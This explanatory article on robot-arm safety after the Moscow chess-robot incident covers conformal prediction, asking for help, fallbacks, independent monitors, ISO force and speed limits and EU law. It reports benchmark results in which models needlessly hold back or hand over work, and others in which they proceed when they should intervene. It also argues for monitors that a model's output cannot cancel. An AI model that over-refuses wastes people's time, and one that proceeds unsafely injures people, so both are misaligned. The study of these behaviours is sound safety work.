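Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

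Suppose the developer wants the set to contain the correct piece 95% of the time. They take 99 labelled crops that the classifier has not trained on. For each, they record one minus the softmax value of the correct piece, so a high number means the classifier did badly. They sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest, which might be 0.88. The set for a new crop then contains every piece with a softmax value of at least 12%. A crop with 96% for pawn gives the set {pawn}, and the arm can act. A crop with 70% for pawn and 25% for bishop gives {pawn, bishop}, and the arm should wait or ask.

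In general, with $N$ calibration examples and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the developer takes the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. The set $C(x)$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct label.

If the new crop comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest of the original scores. This holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier produces larger sets, so the arm stops more often.

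However, the argument depends on the new crop coming from the same source as the other 99. Those all showed pieces, and a finger has no correct label among the six. A score of 99.6% for pawn gives the finger the set {pawn}, which the arm treats as certain. This failure is also hard to notice, because if hands appear in one crop in 1,000 and the method fails on all of them, its overall success rate only falls from 95% to 94.9%.

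Adding hands to the calibration data, with "hand" as a seventh label, would restore the guarantee only on average. The method may still be wrong 5% of the time, and those errors could include every hand. Setting the error rate to 1 in 10,000 would allow fewer such errors, but the method would then need at least 9,999 calibration examples before it could exclude any label.

Rudner and Toner argue that the assumption of unchanged conditions fails in the applications where people most want a warning, and that the failure is often impossible to detect. A new lamp or a different chess set could void the guarantee without any sign in the output.

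### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, prompts a language model to write several possible next steps, labels them A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick a letter and uses the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot presents them to a person, who picks one or halts the robot.

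In a task with several steps, each action changes the next scene, which violates the assumption behind the guarantee. KnowNo handles this by treating the whole task as one example and scoring it by its worst step.

The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Completed if it never asked |
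|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate with the toy food, but the robot needed help at least once in 92% of those trials. With a simpler way of building the sets, tuned to be right equally often, the robot asked for help 14 percentage points more often in both tests.

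In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans, but the robot failed to carry out some of the correct ones. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. KnowNo also met its target with GPT-3.5, a worse language model that was biased towards options D and E. It did so by asking for help 86% of the time.

KnowNo's language model works from a written description of the scene. If the detector labels the finger "white pawn on e4" and the instruction is to capture that pawn, there is only one sensible next step, so the robot would probably grip the finger without asking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a correct description, an arm that can carry out the plan, and a person who answers faithfully.

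Later systems relax some of these assumptions. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the image, so the prediction set contains regions that might show the requested object. In one version, the robot grasps when the choice is unambiguous and asks otherwise. But the set can include only regions the system has proposed, so it couldn't include a finger the system had overlooked.

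In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) criticise KnowNo for assuming that the arm can execute any plan. Their system draws ten candidate movements from a policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of the scene, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then scores each description and a "none of the above" option, and conformal prediction uses the scores to form a set of options. The robot acts if the set contains one movement and asks a question if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to steer the arm and learns from the correction.

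The test used a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins. An earlier system without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear but only 15 when they were ambiguous. Asking questions added another 15 points in the ambiguous cases. People had to steer the arm about 6% of the time, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. Prompting the model to reason step by step before giving its scores made it worse at deciding when to ask, and some versions asked nearly every time.

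This is closer to what a chess arm would need, because "none of the above" covers the case where every available movement is bad. But the guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen. If the learned scene model was trained without examples of hands, it may predict a captured pawn when the movement would injure a finger.

### How well current models choose a response

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether general-purpose models choose well among more than two responses. It includes 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images from a robot's work. For a single image, the model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or proceed with restrictions. For a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. A decision counts as completely right only if the response, the explanation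 of the risk and the proposed next action are all right.

| Model | Completely right, single images | Completely right, sequences | Went ahead when it should have intervened, sequences | Held back when it was safe to proceed, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.1% | 22.8% |
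| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

No model in the comparison did better overall than Claude Opus 5.5, which chose the right type of response in about 72% of cases. Three experts labelled a sample of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, and their majority choice matched the reference in over 90% of the sample.

The best models mostly err towards caution. Whether that is good enough depends on how much worse an injury is than a needless pause. In the earlier example, a hand is in the way in one move in 1,000, and a crushed finger is as bad as 10,000 pauses. If the error rates for sequences also apply to the arm, Claude Opus 5.5 would do harm equal to about 0.76 pauses per move, with 0.42 from needless waiting and 0.34 from injuries. GPT-6 Astra would wait less but injure more, for a total of about 0.96. The total would be 10 for an arm that always moved and 1 for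 an arm that never moved. Both models would therefore be far better than no check, but only a little better than leaving the arm switched off. This calculation is rough, and the real figures could be very different because the benchmark has no chess tasks.

Models also confuse failures they can fix with failures that need a person. Claude Opus 5.5 handed a person 22.2% of the cases it could have recovered from itself, which wastes that person's time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the more dangerous mistake of trying to recover in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. After Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40,000 examples, it never tried to recover in a case that needed a person. But the share of recoverable cases it handed over rose from 7.1% to 55.6%.

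Recognising a danger doesn't always lead to a safe action. GPT-6 Astra proposed an inadequate action or inadequate restrictions in 27.1% of the sequences where it had correctly chosen to proceed with restrictions and had identified the risk. A chess robot might likewise identify the finger, decide to continue carefully, and still hit it.

Models have become better at refusing dangerous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in simulated homes, refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In *EmbodiSafety*, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to proceed with a harmful goal. Yet the models that Leet and colleagues tested on a real robot almost never refused to put a battery pack in water. The instructions differed, but the test format may matter too. *EmbodiSafety* lists refusal as a possible answer,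 which prompts a model to consider danger, whereas a working robot normally receives only a task.

The scores also depend on more than vision. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image tasks completely right when it received both the image and the instruction, and 32.3% when it received only the instruction. The images came from generated video, because staging real hazards would be dangerous, so no robot had to carry out the decisions.

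### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is what the robot does when it detects that its perception may be unreliable. Stopping can be an unsafe fallback because it preserves the current situation, which may already be hurting someone.

| Fallback | Suits | Can injure when |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | A hand near the arm but not touching it | The gripper already holds a finger, or the arm is pressing on one |
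| Retreat | An arm whose way back is clear | The gripper still holds the finger, or someone is behind the arm |
| Open the gripper | A trapped finger, or a light piece in the gripper | The object is heavy, hot or sharp and would fall on someone |
| Ask | An arm that is still and touching nobody | Someone is trapped while the robot waits for an answer |

If the example arm freezes with its gripper closed on a finger, the motor may keep squeezing. Cutting the power may not help either, since some grippers stay closed without power. The arm should open the gripper, keep still while the child pulls the finger out, and then lift away, because lifting sooner would drag the finger along. If the arm is pressing the finger against the board from above, opening the gripper won't free it, and the arm has to move straight up or go slack so that someone can push it away.

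To pick the right fallback, the arm needs some sign that it has gripped the wrong thing, which the gripper can supply without a camera. If the planner expects a pawn 12 millimetres wide and the gripper's fingers meet resistance at 15 millimetres, something is wrong. This check would miss a human finger as wide as the pawn, so the gripper should also have one obvious button that opens it. In Moscow, the staff reportedly pressed buttons on a tablet while the gripper held the child's finger.

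Chow's rule still applies here, but the penalty for waiting has changed. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty that can vary by input. Waiting loses only a few seconds when the arm is above an empty board, but it makes the injury worse every second once the gripper has closed on a finger.

A car has the same problem. Stopping in the road is usually safer than driving on blindly, but a car that has stopped on top of a person may be crushing them. Driving away can be worse, as happened when the Cruise taxi dragged the woman underneath it. The software therefore has to keep the car still and call people who can lift it, which requires detecting that someone may be underneath.

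Learned policies have trouble even stopping. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that avoided a prohibited task when they controlled the arm from the start, but completed it when they took over partway through. Its proposed remedy, SAFI, trains the policy to switch to a holding response from any point in the task. In simulated LIBERO tasks, the trained policy rarely completed the prohibited task, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. In one example, the robot keeps holding a bottle instead of putting it down. That is a sensible fallback for a bottle, but a policy that learned to keep holding whenever it was uncertain would be dangerous if a finger were in the gripper.

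Cutting the power doesn't necessarily make a walking robot safe either, because the robot can fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid at a conveyor. To avoid a fall, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop message instead of cutting its power. The robot's onboard computer, which receives the message, isn't a certified safety device, so the stop depends on uncertified software.

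Asking works best after the arm has reached a safe position. The robot should also word its request to suit the person. A child asked "Is this a pawn?" may answer wrongly. It is better to say "Please take your hand off the board", because moving the hand removes the danger however the classifier has labelled it. If the robot asks too often, people may start approving its requests without looking.

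### A separate check that can overrule the model

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. This is an opinion piece, but its argument is strong for the chess robot, because most of the methods so far in this section rely on a camera and a learned model, the same parts that may have mistaken the finger for a pawn.

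A separate monitor can be very simple. One example is a light curtain, a row of light beams with sensors opposite them. A light curtain around the board would stop the arm whenever a hand broke a beam, and it wouldn't need to tell a finger from a sleeve. The arm would also break the beams, so the designer would have to leave it a gap or mount it inside the curtain. The humanoid at the conveyor has a light curtain on the one side of its workspace that people can enter.

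A turn interlock prevents the arm from moving during the player's turn. In its weak form, the player presses a button to start the arm but can then reach back in. A stronger version would have two buttons beside the board that the player must hold down, one with each hand, while the arm moves. Letting go of either would stop the arm, so a child couldn't reach out to recapture on d1 without stopping it first. The buttons wouldn't protect a second child standing at the table, but the light curtain would.

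Engineers call a part like this a safety function, which means its failure would directly raise the risk of injury. It needs three properties that a neural network usually lacks. First, engineers can test it in all the conditions that matter, for example by breaking each beam in turn. Second, a failure such as a cut wire stops the arm, just as a hand in the beam does. Third, its signal goes straight to the motors, so neither the planner nor the language model can cancel it.

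Even an imperfect monitor is valuable if it fails independently of the classifier. If the classifier misses one hand in ten and the light curtain misses one in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, one hand in 10,000 will be missed by both. A second neural network using the same camera might do as well as the light curtain in tests but miss the same hands as the classifier, for instance when the lens is dirty.

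A safety rule can look like a separate monitor but depend on the model it is meant to check. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a humanoid with precise rules for slowing down near people, based on an industrial safety standard. Its designers recognised that its camera was not a certified safety sensor, so they added a rule that the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. But these rules are part of the language model's instructions, which it receives only once, at the start, so they work only if the model keeps following them. The camera rule also doesn't help when the camera is working but a person's hand is outside the picture.

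Google DeepMind combines both approaches. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting, and lower-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. The report describes "triggering" these systems "when needed", but does not make clear whether they also work when the model detects no need for them. The company has since released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as safer. For a developer building on such a model, the important test is whether the arm still stops when the model's output is a confident instruction to continue.

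Monitors also have drawbacks. A light curtain stops the arm for a dangling sleeve as well as for a finger, and each false alarm gives the operators a reason to switch it off. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking on its Tempe test car while Uber's software was driving. A monitor also has to react early enough for the arm to stop before it reaches the hand, and how early that is depends on the arm's speed.

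## Limiting distance, speed and force so that a wrong label does not injure

A gripper too weak to hurt a finger protects the child even when the light curtain, the camera and the classifier all fail. To choose among these protections, engineers first list the ways a machine could hurt someone, including when a person ignores the instructions.

### Risk assessment and the boy who moved early

ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machines, sets out the general method. The designer describes how people will use the machine, lists the hazards, estimates each risk from how severe and how likely the harm is, and reduces the risks that are too high. On the example arm, the jaws could close on a finger, the gripper could press a hand against the board, or the arm could hit the face of a child leaning over the pieces.

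The list has to include foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) also includes such misuse in ISO 10218-2, its standard for robots installed to do a particular job. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition leaves the general method to ISO 12100, but lengthens the list of tasks an installer must consider from 10 to 22 and adds a separate assessment of contact between people and moving parts.

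It is easy to foresee that a seven-year-old might recapture too early. Chess players learn to recapture without much thought, and a robot arm that has just taken a piece off the board looks as if it has finished its move. Kramnik made much the same mistake with Kosteniuk's robot in 2010.

ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies. The designer first tries to remove the hazard or make it harmless, for instance by using a weaker gripper. Guards and protective devices, such as a light curtain, come second. Warnings and instructions come last, for whatever risk remains, and a designer shouldn't rely on them where one of the first two remedies could have been used.

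When Smagin said that the boy had broken the safety rules, he was describing a failure of the weakest remedy, telling people how to behave. He proposed more of the same when he said that children apparently need to be warned. Nobody has published a risk assessment for the Moscow robot, and it isn't known whether its makers considered a weaker gripper or a guard.

Nima Fazeli, a roboticist at the University of Michigan who built a robot that plays Jenga, criticised the chess robot on similar grounds. His complaints, listed by Crowe (2022) in *Jenga robot creator reviews flaws of chess-playing robot*, include a lack of basic safety protocols and the choice of an industrial robot over a collaborative one. The first complaint fits what the video shows. The second needs a qualification, because ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application can be made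 safe for sharing a space with people. A light arm with rounded edges can still break a finger if it has a strong metal gripper.

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that keep the public out and admit only working adults. ISO lists public access among the conditions whose hazards the standard doesn't cover. ISO/TS 15066, the related specification on sharing a space with robots, doesn't apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO (2016) notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. An organiser of children's chess can therefore borrow the methods, but shouldn't assume that the numerical limits are safe for children.

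### Four ways to share a space with an arm

ISO/TS 15066 describes four methods, and they suit a chess game to very different degrees.

| Method | What the robot does | On a chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | Stands still while a person is in its space, with a safety function checking that it doesn't move | Works if the players take turns |
| Hand guiding | Moves only as a person steers it by hand | Pointless, since the robot is the opponent |
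| Speed and separation monitoring | Slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from the person | Depends on the size of the distance |
| Power and force limiting | May touch the person, but too gently to hurt | Works if the arm and gripper are weak and slow enough |

ISO moved most of this material into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the new standard counts only the last three as types of collaboration and treats the monitored stop as a general safety function. Hartmann and colleagues note that the formula for the minimum distance is now binding. The tables of force and pressure limits are still only guidance, but an installer who relies on gentle contact now has to measure the forces.

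### The distance an arm needs in order to stop

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move before the arm stops, $S_r$ is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand can get into the sensing area before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

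Suppose a robot arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a hand that approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the hand covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres before braking and 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.075 metres while braking. To stop before contact, the system must therefore detect the hand from about 0.77 metres away, before adding any allowances, which is more than the width of a tournament chessboard (about 0.45 metres).

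The hand speed of 1.6 metres per second is the fixed value that Himmelsbach and colleagues give for when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that ISO 13855, the standard on how far to place safety devices from a hazard, uses that speed for a walking person and 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. A chess player reaches for the pieces, so the higher value is the more cautious choice.

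| Arm speed | Hand speed | Hand moves | Arm moves | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.125 m | 0.77 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.125 m | 0.93 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.013 m | 0.33 m |

In the last row the arm moves more slowly but brakes just as hard, so it stops in 0.06 seconds instead of 0.3. That cuts the distance by nearly two thirds, but the player's hand would still have to stay at least six squares away, and the arm would take four or five seconds to cross the board.

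The allowances increase the distance. For a light curtain that detects objects of $d$ millimetres, ISO 13855 sets the intrusion allowance at $8(d - 14)$ millimetres. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick must therefore stand another 128 millimetres away. One that detects objects of 14 millimetres needs no such allowance, but a seven-year-old's finger may be thinner than that. The curtain might then react only to the hand behind it.

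Engineers can shorten the required distance by assuming that people move more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace (2026)* uses an assumed hand speed of only 0.8 metres per second and a robot arm speed of 0.3 for a small shared workspace. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and 0.12 metres of allowances, the distance is about 0.35 metres if the arm brakes evenly. The low hand speed is hard to justify for a child snatching at a rook, though it may be reasonable for adults doing a rehearsed task at close range. ISO (2010) warns that even the usual speeds in ISO 13855 do not account for running, jumping or falling.

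A slow detector also increases the safety distance required. If a neural network tracks the hand, its computing time is part of the reaction time, and *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the developer has to use the worst case, not the average. The general-purpose models in RUIBench took longer than about 8 seconds for a quarter of their replies. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 13 metres in 8 seconds.

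Separation monitoring is useful in a factory, where a robot can slow down as someone walks up and speed up again as they leave. It can't work in a chess game where the robot and its opponent both need to reach the same square, such as d1. The arm has to stay still whenever a hand may be over the board, or be too weak and slow to injure the hand.

### How hard an arm may press on a finger

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that, for power and force limiting, ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard. Such contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. ISO bases the limit on pain instead of injury because it would be unethical to squeeze volunteers until they are injured, and because pain normally starts well before injury.

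The specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part and keeps pressing, from transient contact, in which it hits a body part that can move away and the contact lasts less than half a second. The limits for transient contact are at least twice as high. For hands and fingers, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066 (2023)* gives the basic force limit as 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

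A developer can't program an arm to "hit with 140 newtons", so the limit has to become a speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the conversion by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. As it compresses, the two masses approach a common speed, and the energy of motion that they lose goes into the spring. The force is greatest when the spring is most compressed, at which point

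$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}.$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, $v$ is the robot's speed at impact, $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue and $F$ is the peak force. What happens after the peak, such as whether the hand bounces off, doesn't affect the result.

For hands and fingers, ISO/TS 15066 uses an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half of its moving mass plus whatever it carries. If the moving parts of the example arm weigh 8 kilograms, its effective mass is about 4 kilograms. (Zanella and colleagues note that this shortcut usually overestimates the danger but underestimates it in some positions of the arm.)

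At 0.5 metres per second, the arm then hits a free hand with about 99 newtons, well below the doubled limit of 280. But if the gripper comes down on a finger from above, the chessboard holds the finger in place. $m_H$ is then in effect infinite, so the fraction on the left becomes $m_R$ and the force rises to about 274 newtons.

The force of 274 newtons is nearly twice the 140-newton limit for trapped fingers. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has tested pain limits for robots, summarises ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any high-speed contact with a trapped body part. The doubled limit for the first half-second, which 274 newtons would just meet, therefore does not apply. To stay under 140 newtons from the first moment, the arm would have to come down at no more than 0.26 metres per second, about half its normal speed.

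Zanella and colleagues also recommend the cautious calculation for trapped body parts, and they note that ISO/TS 15066 accounts for trapping by changing only the force limit, not the masses. The formula leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after the arm has stopped against the finger, so the controller needs to limit that steady force as well as speed.

### Force, pressure and the people in the pain experiments

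The same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets both a force limit $\hat{F}$ and a pressure limit $\hat{p}$ for each part of the body. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine them into one rule for a contact of area $A$:

$$F(A) = \begin{cases} \hat{p}\,A & \text{for small contact areas} \\ \hat{F} & \text{once } \hat{p}\,A \text{ exceeds } \hat{F}. \end{cases}$$

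If the pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimetre, for example, a jaw that touches the finger over 0.2 square centimetres may press with only 40 newtons, even though the force limit is 140 newtons.

For a gripper, the pressure limit is therefore likely to matter more. The main evidence for that limit comes from a University of Mainz study, which the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) summarises in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers, slowly increasing the force until it began to hurt.

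| Place | Force at which pain began, median | Range for the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Pad of the index finger | 58 N | 35–102 N |
| Chewing muscle | 15 N | 9–26 N |

At least nine in ten of these volunteers felt pain in the fingertip well below 140 newtons. This doesn't by itself show that the force limit is wrong, since the probe was fairly small and the limit is for blunt contact. But meeting the force limit alone gives a developer little assurance that a grip won't hurt. A jaw that presses on a fingertip with 140 newtons over half a square centimetre produces an average pressure of 280 newtons per square centimetre, and half of the volunteers felt pain when the peak pressure reached 185.

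The figures for the chewing muscle matter too, because a seven-year-old's face may be close to the board. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-2 now requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head. Nobody seems to have discussed this in connection with the Moscow robot.

The volunteers were all adults, aged 18 to 66. Age made little difference within that range, but this finding can't be extended to a seven-year-old, whose fingers are smaller and whose bones are still growing. The 40 metalworkers among the volunteers tolerated more pressure than the rest. DGUV cautions against applying the results to people who are ill. The researchers found 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, so the onset of pain seems to be a reasonable limit for healthy adults.

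Other experiments have filled some of the gaps for adults. Behrens and Pliske describe three studies in which volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones, so that they couldn't tense their muscles in advance. To test trapping, a researcher turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against the body, and the volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain. In the impact tests, a weighted pendulum hit the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". The doctors involved ruled out testing the neck muscle as too dangerous.

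The researchers did this work because most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional. DGUV later said the existing limits were based on a literature survey and had never been verified on human subjects. That seems fair for the force limits, but not for the pressure limits for trapping, which came from the Mainz study. By 2019 the new studies had produced a full set of replacement values, but according to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the old ones over unchanged in 2025.

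Sharp edges are a further problem for grippers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era (2026)*, a survey of robot hands, cites measurements in which the impact threshold at the shoulder muscle was about 272 newtons for a cylinder but only 168 for a wedge. The survey found no standard that deals specifically with pinching and crushing by multi-fingered hands.

### The grip a chess piece needs

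How much force does a gripper need to play chess? Each of the two jaws presses on the piece with a force $N$, and friction at each jaw can hold up to $\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. To lift a piece of mass $m$, the jaws need

$$2\mu N \ge mg.$$

For a 50-gram piece and a friction coefficient of 0.3, this gives $N$ = 0.05 × 9.81 / 0.6, or about 0.8 newtons per jaw. That is roughly the weight of an 80-gram object.

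Some margin is sensible, because the arm jerks and the piece may be slippery. With five times the minimum, each jaw presses with about 4 newtons:

| Force | Newtons |
|---|---|
| Needed to hold the piece, per jaw | 0.8 |
| With a fivefold margin | 4 |
| Pain in the most sensitive tenth of adult fingertips | up to 35 |
| Force limit for trapped fingers | 140 |

Even with the margin, the gripper would press with about a ninth of the force that hurt the more sensitive adults. If the jaw touched the finger over only a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure would be about 41 newtons per square centimetre, compared with the 84 that hurt the most sensitive tenth of fingertips. The Mainz figures come only from adults, but the gripper's force is far enough below them that it is very unlikely to break a child's finger.

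The limit should be physical, such as a small motor or a weak spring that closes the jaws, because a software limit depends on the software working correctly. With a weak spring, a child whose finger the classifier labels "pawn, 99.6%" will feel only a light pinch. Physical limits like these are the first remedy in ISO 12100, and they are cheap.

A weak gripper on a strong arm can still crush a finger against the board. The designer could mount the gripper on a sprung slide that gives way upwards under more than a few newtons, and switch off the downward motion when the slide moves. A lighter arm would also help, since the force on a trapped finger grows with the square root of the arm's effective mass. Cutting that mass from 4 kilograms to 1 would halve the force at the same speed.

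According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, puts very weak robots without significant hazards in a separate class with lower requirements for their control systems. A purpose-built chess arm might qualify, but an ordinary factory arm programmed to play chess probably wouldn't, even if it usually moves gently.

### What an accident-free record proves

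A clean record, such as the 15 years without an incident that Smagin cited, does not make these limits unnecessary. Suppose a robot has played 10,000 games and injured nobody. If every game carries the same independent chance $p$ of an injury, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1 in 3,300. So the record rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a robot that played 30 games a day would injure someone about every four months.

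After $n$ games without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ per game. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million games without an injury.

The assumption that every game carries the same chance of injury is also doubtful, since careful adults seldom put a hand in the arm's way. Suppose opponents reached in at the wrong time only ten times in those 10,000 games, and the arm happened to miss each time. Ten misses are compatible with a 26% chance of injury per reach. If children reach in at the wrong time once every 20 games, the same robot could injure a child about every 77 games, and its injury-free record with adults would not reveal this.

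Near misses would have been more informative. An operator who logged every hand in the arm's path would have had ten events to study instead of none, and could have asked what would have happened had each hand been a few centimetres further into it.

### Rules for safety functions that learn

The same arithmetic makes it hard to approve a neural network as a safety function. Installers of industrial robots have generally had to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by running the machine, they would need about three million hours, or some 340 years, without a failure. For ordinary safety devices, engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and other parts, and from how the device checks itself. That calculation doesn't work for a network that mistakes a child's sleeve for the tabletop, because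 no part has broken.

ISO and its sister body IEC addressed the problem in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but no binding requirements. The report sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them, and the technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it. A network that stops the arm when it detects a hand is in the most demanding group of uses. The classifier that labels the pieces could be in the least demanding group if the gripper is weak or an independent device stops the arm. The two bodies have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

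In practice, developers mostly avoid the problem by pairing learned policies with fixed limits on speed and force and with zones the robot can't enter, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Training can also make the policies themselves safer. In one experiment the survey cites, it cut a measure of safety violations by 83.6%. That leaves about a sixth of the violations, and a spring would limit the force in those cases too.

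Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, explain that under EU product liability, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The injured person has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. This can be very hard with a neural network, even for an expert who has its training data and logs. A defect such as a gripper that closes with a hundred times the necessary force would be much easier to explain to a judge. Under a new EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

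Two EU laws cover learned safety functions before a product is sold. The Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A hand detector that keeps learning after delivery clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether the description covers a network that its developer trains once and then freezes.

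The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also sets strict rules for high-risk systems, which can include AI that serves as a safety component of a product. The EU has postponed the start of these rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

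Even before the postponement, Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) called the overlap between the two laws confusing in *Embodied AI*. They recommend mandatory testing and certification for robots that use AI. For now, a company that plans to sell a chess robot with a learned hand detector in Europe in 2027 has to start with the Machinery Regulation.
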